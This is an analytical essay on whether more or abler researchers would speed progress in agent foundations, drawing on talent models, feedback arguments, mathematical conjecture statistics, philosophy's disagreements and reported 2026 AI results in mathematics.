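Benson-Tilsen estimates that three times two decades of alignment research would not come close to a solution. Serial time alone doesn't easily explain this, because he also thinks it is hardly feasible to direct people to the parts that matter. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* he gives several possible reasons why directing them is so hard. People may lack the patience to live with unanswered questions, or what Yudkowsky, borrowing a term from computer security, calls "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail. They may be overconfident, as Wei Dai suspects, or not intelligent enough. Benson-Tilsen doesn't know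 which of these is true. People might be able to learn patience and caution, so only a lack of intelligence would clearly imply that people as they are now cannot do the work.

Another participant in that discussion says more definitely that the people now working on alignment don't seem capable of making progress. This person says humanity should stop developing artificial general intelligence and make people more intelligent in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares take much the same position.

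In the simplest model of this view, a problem requires some minimum level of ability, and people below that threshold contribute nothing, however many they are. If a fraction *p* of the population is above the threshold and a field recruits *n* people at random, the chance of getting at least one who can solve the problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, a field can eventually overcome the difficulty by hiring more people.

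*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* puts the threshold far higher. It argues that creating advanced AI safely will probably require solving philosophical problems that people now alive could not solve in the few decades available. It aims to create many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above the average. On the usual bell curve, about one person in a billion is more than six standard deviations above average, and about one in a trillion is more than seven. Among eight billion people, we should therefore expect about eight above six, and there is only about a 0.8% chance that anyone is above seven, so a field that hired everyone on Earth would probably still fail.

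This also explains why people who believe in a high threshold prefer intelligence amplification to recruitment. If everyone's ability rose by one standard deviation, the share of people above the old seven-deviation mark would increase a thousandfold, from one in 10^12 to one in 10^9. No recruitment campaign could match that in the extreme tail. The calculation assumes that the bell curve holds far beyond the range in which anyone can measure ability, and that the threshold is as high as they believe. If the threshold were four standard deviations, roughly one person in 30,000 would qualify, and the world would already have about a quarter of a million suitable people.

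A heavy-tailed model is less drastic, with no threshold but a few people who achieve far more than everyone else. Suppose the chance that a researcher's best contribution is worth more than *x* is *x*^(−α), where *x* is at least 1 and a smaller α means more extreme differences. Among *n* researchers, the expected number whose best contribution is worth more than *x* is *n* × *x*^(−α). The best contribution among them is typically worth about *n*^(1/α), the value of *x* at which this expected number is 1.

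If α is 1, having 100 times as many researchers makes the best contribution about 100 times as valuable. The multiple falls to 10 if α is 2, and to about three if α is 4. A reader of Soares's argument who simulated such a model found that the value of the best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of people, which is what happens when α is close to 1. The gain is much smaller under a bell curve, where the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

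Heavy-tailed talent is therefore a reason to hire more people, since each recruit might be the one who matters. The formula has the same shape as the economists' *L*^λ, with 1/α in place of λ. A field with α = 2 and a field with λ = 0.5 both gain tenfold from a hundredfold increase in staff, so we can't tell from total output which model is right, though the models differ in who produces that output. The heavy-tailed gain also depends on recruits being as good, on average, as the people already there. If the first ten people were the best available, the next ninety will add less than the formula predicts.

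Benson-Tilsen argues for amplification in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He reports that Yudkowsky hopes much more intelligent humans would solve alignment, and sees amplification as perhaps the main way out if people first delay advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen himself argues that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build powerful AI can also learn from many failures, while people trying to build it safely may get only one attempt. The safety group therefore depends more on having the right ideas beforehand, so he thinks extra intelligence would help it more.

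One objection is that some of the more intelligent people would work on making AI more powerful. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a valid argument, but replies that such people would also see the danger more easily, and that AI developers would find it harder to dismiss critics plainly more intelligent than themselves. He concedes that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs. Both the objection and the reply are guesses about how people who don't yet exist would behave.

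Time is a more serious difficulty. A commenter on *New cause area*, a proposal to fund intelligence amplification, notes that an enhanced child born today would not be a working researcher for 20 to 25 years. Only then could the child begin one of the long pieces of research in Soares's model, which would take about as long again. If advanced AI arrives within 15 years, it will come before the child's research starts. *FAQ*, a defence of enhancing people by changing the genes they pass on to their children, calls this a very common objection. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen answers that there is a substantial chance of having enough time, and that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory work faster. People who expect advanced AI within a decade have little reason to count on amplification unless governments also stop AI development, so supporters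 of amplification tend to want both.

The best reply to this account is that few of the ablest people have tried. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* begins with a report that leading mathematicians are joining AI companies without having thought about the risks for five minutes. A mathematician in the discussion has just opened a public collection of problems for colleagues who want to work on AI safety. It began as more than 100 pages, arranged into eight research agendas, that AI models produced while he was writing a survey. If experienced mathematicians take up such problems and make no progress, that would strengthen the case for a very high threshold. So far, a few dozen researchers have failed to solve the central problems, which we would also expect if the threshold were much lower.

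### Feedback

Adding more researchers, or abler ones, is of limited use if nobody can tell which theories are right. Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* started the most detailed argument about this. Altair says the work differs from ordinary mathematics because it is supposed to explain something real, and from ordinary science because he sees no use for experiments in what he does. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to state and prove theorems.

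The longest reply comes from a critic who does not work on AI safety. The critic objects that for every simple mathematical model that captures something real, a vast number of similar-looking models don't. The critic argues that people overestimate how far elegance can guide them because they remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Theorists can tell which kind of model they have only by regularly checking it against evidence. The critic also quotes the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who holds that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without such checks.

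A simple calculation shows how much feedback could matter. Suppose a theory needs 20 correct steps, and a good theorist gets each one right with probability 0.8. If every mistake shows up immediately, the theorist can retry each step until it is right, and needs about 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 attempts. If mistakes never show up, the chance that the finished theory is correct is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. A hundred theorists working independently would then produce about one correct theory and 99 wrong ones, and nobody could tell which one was correct. Ten times as many theorists would produce about ten correct theories, but these would be just as hard to recognise.

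Another commenter, Nate Showell, compares agent foundations with string theory. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has criticised string theorists for studying conditions that no experiment can reach, such as those of the very early universe. Showell thinks agent foundations researchers do the same by reasoning about idealised superintelligent systems. He adds that both groups use what we can observe mainly as targets to fit their theories to, and make no testable predictions about systems that exist or soon will.

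Altair answers that he wants to understand agency in general, not to build a theory of idealised superintelligence. His theory should make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell replies that he meant the method of reasoning about extreme intelligence, whatever the goal of that reasoning, and that the field has persistently failed to connect its idealised models to real systems. Altair denies that reasoning about extreme intelligence is his method, or the main method of Garrabrant, Demski or Wentworth.

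The comparison with string theory is unfair to some of this work. A logical inductor is an idealisation, but the theorem about natural latents applies to any two systems that meet its conditions, including ordinary neural networks. Testing string theory directly would take energies far beyond any existing machine, whereas anyone can train a small network. The shortage of experiments on natural abstractions is therefore easier to fix than the shortage in string theory, and researchers have less excuse for it.

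Cole Wyeth, who worked on the corrected grain of truth result, expected language models to be reasonably good at predicting the universal distribution (the weighting by program length that AIXI uses) from examples in the prompt, without further training. An experiment apparently confirmed this. Wyeth calls the connection to theory very loose, and the prediction concerns learning more than agency, but it shows that theorists can sometimes test their predictions on existing AI.

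Altair also says his critics have misread his remark about experiments. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and he will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he had no such theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more years. His critics want partial results tested before the theory is finished. If a theory needs many steps in sequence, leaving the tests until the end is risky, because a mistake in the second year could invalidate all the later work.

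A defender of the essay lists ideas that came from thought before any experiment, including Einstein's relativity of simultaneity, Turing's machines and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be stored in an irregular crystal. She adds that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few great successes may justify many failures. The critic replies that such theories succeeded because scientists later tested them, corrected them and rejected their rivals. Both can be right about Einstein, but in none of her examples did thought alone show that a theory described the physical world.

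Altair's favourite example, Turing, supports his critics in one respect. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing developed his theory to settle David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide which mathematical statements are provable. Altair acknowledged that he was not very confident in his version. If the commenters are right, Turing didn't need experiments because he had a well-posed problem to test his definition against. Researchers trying to define agency lack a comparable problem for testing their definitions.

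Even without experiments, researchers get some feedback from proofs, which expose mistakes in a derivation, and from test cases such as the five-and-ten problem, which expose bad definitions. The calculation with 20 unchecked steps is therefore too pessimistic for problems with a list of agreed properties, as logical uncertainty had. It is more accurate for logical counterfactuals, where researchers have agreed on hardly any such properties.

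Supporters of amplification and Altair's critics agree that theorists get too little feedback, but they disagree about what to do. Benson-Tilsen wants better thinkers because he thinks experiments cannot show in advance whether the first very powerful system will be safe. Altair's critics want theorists to test their ideas on weaker systems. Who is right depends on whether weak and powerful agents obey the same principles. A successful theory of agency would have to answer that question, but nobody has developed such a theory yet.

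### Which observation would tell them apart

The four accounts would be easiest to tell apart by observing who makes the decisive advances after many able researchers join the field, and what changed just before each advance. Counting results would not be enough, because a hundredfold increase in staff could produce the same tenfold increase in results whether many recruits shared the work or one exceptional recruit was responsible.

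| Limit | Who makes the decisive advances | What comes just before them |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | Many different people, including ordinary newcomers | A rise in the number of people on the problem |
| Serial years | Often people who learned the previous theory as students | A long interval since the previous advance, however many people joined |
| Exceptional thinkers | The same few people, on one problem after another | The arrival of one of those people |
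| Feedback | Whoever is working on the problem at the time | A new experiment or an agreed test, with or without new staff |

The three solved problems are only weak evidence for any of these accounts. The overlap among the people who solved them could reflect exceptional ability or just a small field, and the agreed list of properties that preceded logical induction suggests that feedback mattered. A much larger field would help to separate these explanations, as would a problem that gained a good test while the same people kept working on it. Natural abstractions could be such a problem if somebody ran the missing experiments on neural networks and the same researchers then advanced the theory quickly.

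Trammell suggests a more controlled experiment, in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and see at what size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Because every group would start with the same knowledge and have the same fixed amount of time, researchers could separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. His example is making the training of a small language model more efficient, where a computer can score every attempt. Nobody can yet score a proposed definition of agency this way, so the experiment would work best on problems where feedback is already plentiful.

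## What mathematics, philosophy and other sciences show about adding researchers

Agent foundations has never had many researchers, so evidence about what a much larger field would achieve has to come from other fields. Mathematics, the chip industry and academic philosophy have employed far more people, and their records suggest that extra researchers help most where anyone can tell whether an answer is right. These records are hard to interpret, though, because growing fields also take on more problems.

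### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody has proposed but nobody has proved. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) took about 160 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia and found usable dates for 144. Mathematicians had settled 60 of these by January 2012. The simplest model that fits the data gives every open conjecture a 1% chance of being settled each year, however old it is. Under this model, the average wait is 100 years, and half of all conjectures are settled within 69 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.01). Three other models fitted about equally well.

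Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a similar exercise by the research group AI Impacts, which collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which treats an unsolved conjecture as having lasted at least until now. It found a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to an average wait of about 169 years and a 0.6% chance of being solved each year. Both samples come from Wikipedia, so the rough agreement between their results is not independent confirmation.

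Fame distorts both estimates. A conjecture that someone proves within a year rarely becomes well known, and Hisano and Sornette think their list lacks many that took between a few years and a few decades. These omissions make mathematics look slower than it is. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, which would make mathematics look faster than it is.

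If agent foundations problems were like famous conjectures, a problem open since 2013 would have an 88% chance of still being open 13 years later at Hisano and Sornette's rate, and a 93% chance at Bergal's. The field's record so far is therefore no sign that its problems are unusually hard. It is also no sign of a staff shortage, because famous conjectures stay open this long even though any mathematician in the world is free to work on them. The comparison also treats agent foundations as further along than it is, since a conjecture's age is counted from when somebody states it precisely, and nobody has done that for logical counterfactuals.

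Forecasts for individual problems deserve little trust. Earlier writers had used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, by 2024. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%, which matches a constant rate of 1% a year over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was first stated (1 − e^(−0.53)). But the problem was still open in 2012, so at that rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. It was still unsolved at the end of 2024. Past rates may soon be a poor guide as well, since Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved over half the problems in First Proof, a test of advanced mathematics.

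### Whether more mathematicians meant faster proofs

Hisano and Sornette use world population, which rose about ninefold between 1750 and 2012, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If a conjecture's yearly chance of being resolved were proportional to the number of mathematicians, it should also have risen about ninefold. A constant yearly chance of 1% therefore seems to show that the extra people made no difference.

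We can't tell from these data what would happen if ten times as many people worked on the same few problems, which is what matters for agent foundations. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, faster than world population. If the number of mathematicians grew about equally fast, there were roughly as many of them per conjecture at the end as at the beginning, so we would expect a constant rate if each mathematician kept solving problems at the same pace. Hisano and Sornette say that population growth largely hides the true distribution of waiting times. They also think world population probably understates the growth in mathematicians, but they give no figure. If the number of mathematicians grew faster than the number of conjectures, the constant rate is mild evidence that they got in each other's way or faced harder problems.

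Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, studied 61 conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The time from statement to proof did not change significantly over that period, although the number of publications grew exponentially. They conclude that people have been acquiring knowledge at a steady pace.

This part of the study, however, provides almost no evidence about the effect of adding researchers. Its sample contains only solved problems, so faster progress may not lower the average age at proof. If mathematicians suddenly became much better at proofs, they would solve a backlog of very old problems along with the new ones, and each old problem would raise the average. Andrew Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, when it was some 350 years old. Sixty-one cases are also too few to detect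 a modest trend.

The main part of the study covers 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020. Kang and colleagues treat the publications as a network joined by citations and calculate how much the network's structure reduces uncertainty, which they take as a measure of knowledge. By this measure, knowledge grew roughly linearly while the number of papers grew exponentially. The growth rate of knowledge sometimes changed abruptly, usually around the time of very disruptive papers, but the number of publications showed no unusual change at those points. A field that speeds up after a new idea, rather than after a surge in papers, fits the feedback or exceptional-thinker accounts better than the total-hours account.

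The measure is new, though, and ignores the papers' content. It also assigns about 91% of knowledge to 9% of publications. If the contributions followed the heavy-tailed formula from the previous section, α would be about 1.04, so making the field 100 times larger would make the expected value of its best contribution more than 80 times as high. That would be a strong argument for hiring, but the true differences in value may be much smaller, because a measure based on citations favours older papers, which others have had more time to build on.

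### Chips, citations and Soviet mathematicians

The best-known evidence that research is getting harder comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They found that productivity fell sharply across a range of industries, products and firms, and that growth continued because the number of researchers rose enough to offset the decline. For example, chip density has long doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

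Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions Bloom and colleagues' use of percentages to measure progress, since research that looks harder by this measure may look easier by another. After twenty doublings, chips are about a million times as dense, so the next doubling adds about a million times as many transistors per chip as the first did. With 18 times the staff, each researcher adds more than 50,000 times as many. In the idea production function, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.8 if λ is 1, which means earlier results make later ones easier to find.

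Measuring progress in percentages is reasonable for chips because the industry plans around doublings. Agent foundations has no such quantity. Nobody can say by what percentage logical induction improved the theory of agents, or whether the next result of equal value needs more people. The comparison is still useful because the chip industry kept its pace by hiring, in a field where engineers can measure whether a new design works. Natural abstractions is the agent foundations problem that comes closest to having such a test.

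Researchers in large fields may also have trouble noticing good work. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured how concentrated citations are and how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes over time. In subjects that publish many papers a year, the same central papers stay on top, and new papers that don't refer to them have trouble getting published, read and cited. According to Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021), a plausible reason is that busy researchers judge a new paper by comparing it with existing paradigms instead of on its merits.

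The main weakness of this evidence is that fields grow as they age. A young field may try many directions, settle on a good one and then attract more people, in which case its maturity explains both its size and its stable canon. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A stable canon might even be a good sign, if the central papers are right.

Agent foundations is far too small for its readers to be overwhelmed. A recent yearly survey listed about 30 papers from its subfields, whereas the average subject in Chu and Evans's data has some 370,000 papers in total. Even with ten times as many researchers, one determined person could still follow the literature. But growth could cause trouble sooner than in an experimental subject. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), suggests that in large fields, tools that small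 laboratories can easily check, such as CRISPR gene editing and deep learning, still spread quickly, while theoretical ideas spread much less easily. This is an opinion, not a finding, but it fits the worry that theorists with no agreed test will rely on reputation.

None of these studies varied only the number of researchers, but the collapse of the Soviet Union came closer to doing so. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (NBER, 2012). Borjas and Doran used publications, citations and affiliations to track American mathematicians after 1992. Those whose research overlapped with Soviet work became less productive and less likely to write "home run" papers. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing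 actively. The émigrés' output filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total.

The émigrés were already mathematicians, so emigration changed where they worked without adding many thinker-hours to the world. The study therefore can't show what extra hours would have achieved, though its results look discouraging for anyone who wants to add able people to a theoretical field. The moves to weaker institutions also suggest that mathematicians were competing for a limited number of good posts. Those who lose out may produce less even if plenty of problems remain.

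Agent foundations would need new funding, posts and supervisors along with new researchers. Demski had much less time for research in 2024 because he lost his post and had to look for funding. Newcomers competing for the same grants would add fewer research hours than their number suggests, and might displace people who already know the subject.

### Why many philosophers do not converge

Philosophy shows what can happen when many able people work for a long time without a decisive test. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. He counts questions that seemed big at the start of a period, since people call a question big today partly because they still disagree about it.

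Part of his evidence is a 2009 survey sent to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, roughly 47% of whom replied. More than 80% of respondents agreed on only one of the 30 questions, answering that there is an external world and we can know about it. The leading answer had less than 60% support on 23 questions. On Newcomb's problem, 31% favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave another answer, such as that they were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough.

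A single survey can't show whether agreement is growing, so Chalmers also compares two old lists of problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set out in 1900, and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

Chalmers attributes the lack of agreement in philosophy to its premises. Proofs start from axioms that almost no mathematician will reject, but a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. They deny it and adjust their theory, and the debate resumes with better versions of both positions. For example, defenders of functional decision theory responded to MacAskill's bomb case by denying its premise that no good theory would recommend taking the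 bomb. More participants would find more cases and more replies, but it's hard to see how they would produce a premise that both sides must accept.

A shortage of philosophers can't explain the disagreement. If the 2,000 philosophers spent an eighth of their time on research, they would do 250 researcher-years of work every year, about as much as the high estimate for all of agent foundations since 2013. They divide that time among hundreds of questions, but philosophers have worked on some of them for centuries.

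Chalmers reviews seven deeper explanations and thinks each may be partly right. One is that philosophers sometimes use the same word in different senses. More people could help with this, because careful work can expose such disputes. They could do little if, as other explanations hold, the questions have no objective answers or the answers lie too far from any data. Another explanation is that once people find a reliable way to answer a question, it leaves philosophy and becomes part of a new discipline, as happened with logic and psychology. Agent foundations is in effect an attempt to do this for rational agency. Chalmers warns that the new discipline often doesn't answer the original question. Psychology, for example, has not solved the problem of how mind and body are related.

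Humans may also not be intelligent enough. Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher, argues that if some level of ability is enough to answer the big questions, we are probably below it, because we are unlikely to be just barely at that level and our lack of progress shows that we are not far above it. Chalmers replies that being near a threshold is not so improbable, since humans seem just barely capable of a vast range of science and mathematics. He considers the matter open.

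The most direct reply comes from Daniel Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, who claims that philosophers have solved many problems as their predecessors posed them. He thinks such problems often consist of three claims that can't all be true. David Hume's problem of induction is an example:

1. A belief about the world is reasonable only if we perceive it to be true or it follows logically from what we perceive.
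2. Beliefs about the future meet neither condition.
3. Some beliefs about the future are reasonable.

Almost all philosophers now reject the first claim, because good evidence can make a belief reasonable without logically guaranteeing it. Stoljar concludes that Hume's problem is solved, though people still discuss induction. An article from Oxford University Press, *Philosophy* (2018), makes the same point about a problem W. V. O. Quine raised in 1960. Quine asked how words could have meaning if behaviour must determine what they mean but doesn't. Most specialists now reject the assumption that behaviour must determine meaning.

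Logical induction fits this pattern closely, since it replaced the requirement that a rational person be certain of every logical consequence with a weaker one. Stoljar thinks philosophical problems are usually solved this way, so logical induction is less of an exception than it seems.

His way of counting makes success easier, because a problem tied to one outdated assumption disappears when people drop it. *Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously* objects that some controversies about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the seventeenth century. For agent foundations, the broader question is usually what matters. Someone designing an agent needs to know how it should choose, so showing that Nozick's formulation rested on a mistaken assumption would help only if the question that replaced it had an answer.

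### Two concepts that people needed before they had them

Some of the field's problems require a new concept, and neither surveys nor data on how long past problems took to solve show how long finding one takes. Physics World points out that solving a problem can require mathematicians to invent new objects, as Wiles did for Fermat's Last Theorem, and that posing good problems takes a broader range of skills than solving them. The definitions of computability and probability were themselves achievements.

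People had wanted mechanical reasoning since at least the seventeenth century, when Gottfried Leibniz hoped to settle disputes by calculation. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computing machine in the 1830s. Neither needed to define a mechanical procedure, because anyone who finds one can show it to others. Proving that no procedure exists requires a definition, since the proof has to cover every possible procedure.

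That need arose after 1928, when Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure to decide whether any statement of first-order logic is valid. In 1931 Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem made it seem more likely that no such procedure existed, and its proof introduced a way of coding statements as numbers. By the end of 1936 there were several definitions. Alonzo Church used a formal language for functions, Gödel used systems of equations, and Alan Turing and Emil Post separately described simple machines or workers following instructions. All the definitions turned out to define the same functions.

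Defining computability mainly required earlier results, namely modern logic and Gödel's technique, and a question precise enough to test a definition. Once these existed, a handful of people needed about five years. They did not need a practical use for the concept, since electronic computers came later. If Turing had never worked on the problem, Church's answer would still have appeared in 1936. But Gödel had found Church's proposal unconvincing, and Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper persuaded him. So no single person was essential for finding a definition, though Turing may have been important for getting people to accept it.

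Probability took far longer. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Suppose the first player to win three rounds takes the pot, and the score is two to one. Two more rounds would settle the game, and they can go four equally likely ways. The leader wins in three of them, so the leader should get three-quarters of the pot. For more than two centuries, mathematicians mostly explained probability as the share of equally likely cases.

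The definition fails when there are infinitely many cases. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is ⅓ if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, ½ if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and ¼ if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method seems to treat all chords as equally likely.

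Andrei Kolmogorov provided the standard solution in 1933. He started with a set of possible outcomes and assigned a nonnegative probability to each event, meaning a set of outcomes. The set of all outcomes has probability 1, and the probability that one of several non-overlapping events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite sequence of events. Bertrand's three methods assign three different sets of probabilities to the same chords, so his question has no answer until someone specifies the method.

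Most of this 279-year delay was due to the lack of measure theory, a general way of assigning sizes to complicated sets, which Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue developed around 1900 to solve problems in analysis. A lack of people or practical need can't explain most of the delay, because insurers, astronomers and physicists used probability throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and many of the best mathematicians wrote about it. After measure theory was available, finding the foundation still took another three decades, during which Richard von Mises proposed a rival one based on long-run frequencies. A larger field might have shortened those decades.

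More mathematicians working on analysis could also have shortened the earlier wait. A field can be stuck waiting for earlier results because a neighbouring field is short of thinker-hours, and hiring more people only in probability would not have fixed that shortage. Kolmogorov's axioms also left open the philosophical question of what a probability is. People who think it is a frequency and people who think it is a degree of belief use the same axioms. Mathematicians could make progress because they didn't need to settle that question first.

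### Which comparison fits which problem

Agent foundations is most like ordinary mathematics where existing theory has gaps. The error in the 2016 grain of truth paper and the neglected version of AIXI both concerned precise questions, and with more researchers the field would probably have dealt with them sooner. Mathematics is a weaker comparison for the field's other problems.

| Problem | Closest comparison | Likely effect of more researchers |
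|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Probability after measure theory, with some of the chip industry's ability to test | Faster progress, especially if some of them run experiments |
| Self-trust | Computability after Gödel's theorem | More definitions, with progress if they turn out to agree |
| Logical counterfactuals | Probability before measure theory | Little on the central question until a new tool appears |
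| Decision theory | Russell's problems | Better arguments without agreement |

Research on natural abstractions already has a precise theorem, and work on natural latents and work on condensation have reached related ideas from different starting points. This faintly resembles the state of computability theory in 1936, but two approaches from one small community are much weaker evidence than several definitions that provably coincide. Research on self-trust has an impossibility theorem but no equivalent of Hilbert's question. That equivalent would be a clear task that shows which weaker kind of trust is good enough. If somebody finds one, a few people could make quick progress.

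The comparison for logical counterfactuals is the least certain. People answer easy cases confidently, such as choosing between five dollars and ten, but have no general rule. Probability was once in a similar state, when gamblers could divide stakes correctly but nobody could deal with Bertrand's chords. We know that probability was missing measure theory only because someone later supplied it. Logical counterfactuals may instead be like Russell's problems, or there may be no correct theory to find. For decision theory, the comparison with philosophy is hard to avoid, since Newcomb's problem is one of the questions in Chalmers's survey. The best hope may be to do what Kolmogorov did for probability and find a formal theory that both sides can use while they still disagree about what rationality is.

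All such comparisons suffer from selection bias. Historians write about computability and probability because mathematicians succeeded in defining them, and nobody keeps a list of the everyday notions that mathematicians tried to define and abandoned. Estimates of how long a missing concept takes to find therefore leave out the concepts that were never found. For example, Leibniz's hope of settling all disputes by calculation looked at least as reasonable in its day as a theory of probability did, but it has come true only for small parts of mathematics.

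Lists of problems written in advance avoid this bias. By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved 43% of Hilbert's problems, or 74% if partial solutions count. At the two rates estimated for Wikipedia's conjectures, the figure after 114 years would be 49% or 68%, so those rates may not be badly wrong, at least for problems that a leading mathematician considers worth posing. Russell's list suggests a rate close to zero. Demski and Garrabrant's division of embedded agency into four parts, first published in 2018, could serve as a similar list. It is too early to learn much from it, because even if each part had a 1% chance of being solved each year, there would be about a three in four chance that all four were still open in 2026.

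## What AI systems have done in mathematics and in agent foundations

In 2026 AI companies in effect ran a first rough trial of adding cheap thinker-hours to theory. Their models apparently settled hundreds of mathematical questions that people had already stated precisely, including several famous ones. The few agent foundations researchers who have described using AI models in their work found them useful for looking up known facts and writing code, but almost never for new theory. This contrast suggests that agent foundations lacks well-posed problems more than it lacks hours to work on them. However, the reports from agent foundations are few and informal, and the researchers mostly used different models from those that settled the mathematical questions.

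### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, the first AI result to impress mathematicians widely. Paul Erdős had conjectured that, among *n* points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. Noga Alon of Princeton University described this as arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The model used ideas from a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, Quanta Magazine reports.

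On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of the model Astra. Finding all ten solutions took roughly $2,000 of computing time at an existing model's prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That figure covers only the problems OpenAI chose to report. Later that month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to settle a question about six-dimensional spheres that had been open since 1947. Kakaes suggests in *Transformation* that people had failed partly because an influential 1996 paper claimed that the object Alpöge found could not exist. Mathematicians now think that paper was wrong.

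The largest effort concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. This is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. On 1 September OpenAI set a new model to work on all six unsolved problems. The number of AI agents grew from about 100 to as many as 10,000, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A week later OpenAI announced that a singularity can form if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. One of its researchers said they had not expected to solve any of the six.

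Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 hours, or 440 researcher-years of 2,000 hours each, compared with a high estimate of 261 researcher-years for human work on agent foundations from 2013 to 2025. The run's true total was lower because it started with far fewer agents, and nobody knows how an agent's hour compares with a mathematician's. Even so, a company can now put roughly as much effort into one problem in four days as people have put into a small field over its whole history.

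However, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had already worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, and Buckmaster says OpenAI began only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Whoever is right, the run doesn't show how long 10,000 agents would have needed without the ideas people had already developed.

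OpenAI's October release was much broader. The company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one group for every eleven problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy. People had presumably spent far more than three hours thinking about most of these problems.

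Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The result is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

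This is an unusually direct expert opinion that a famous problem was short of thinker-hours, although ten Balabans would have added exceptional talent as well as hours. Witten takes the opposite view of the problem's other half, the mass gap, which requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. He thinks mathematicians have no comparable starting point there and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Apparently, one half of a well-posed problem can be limited by thinker-hours and the other by difficulty.

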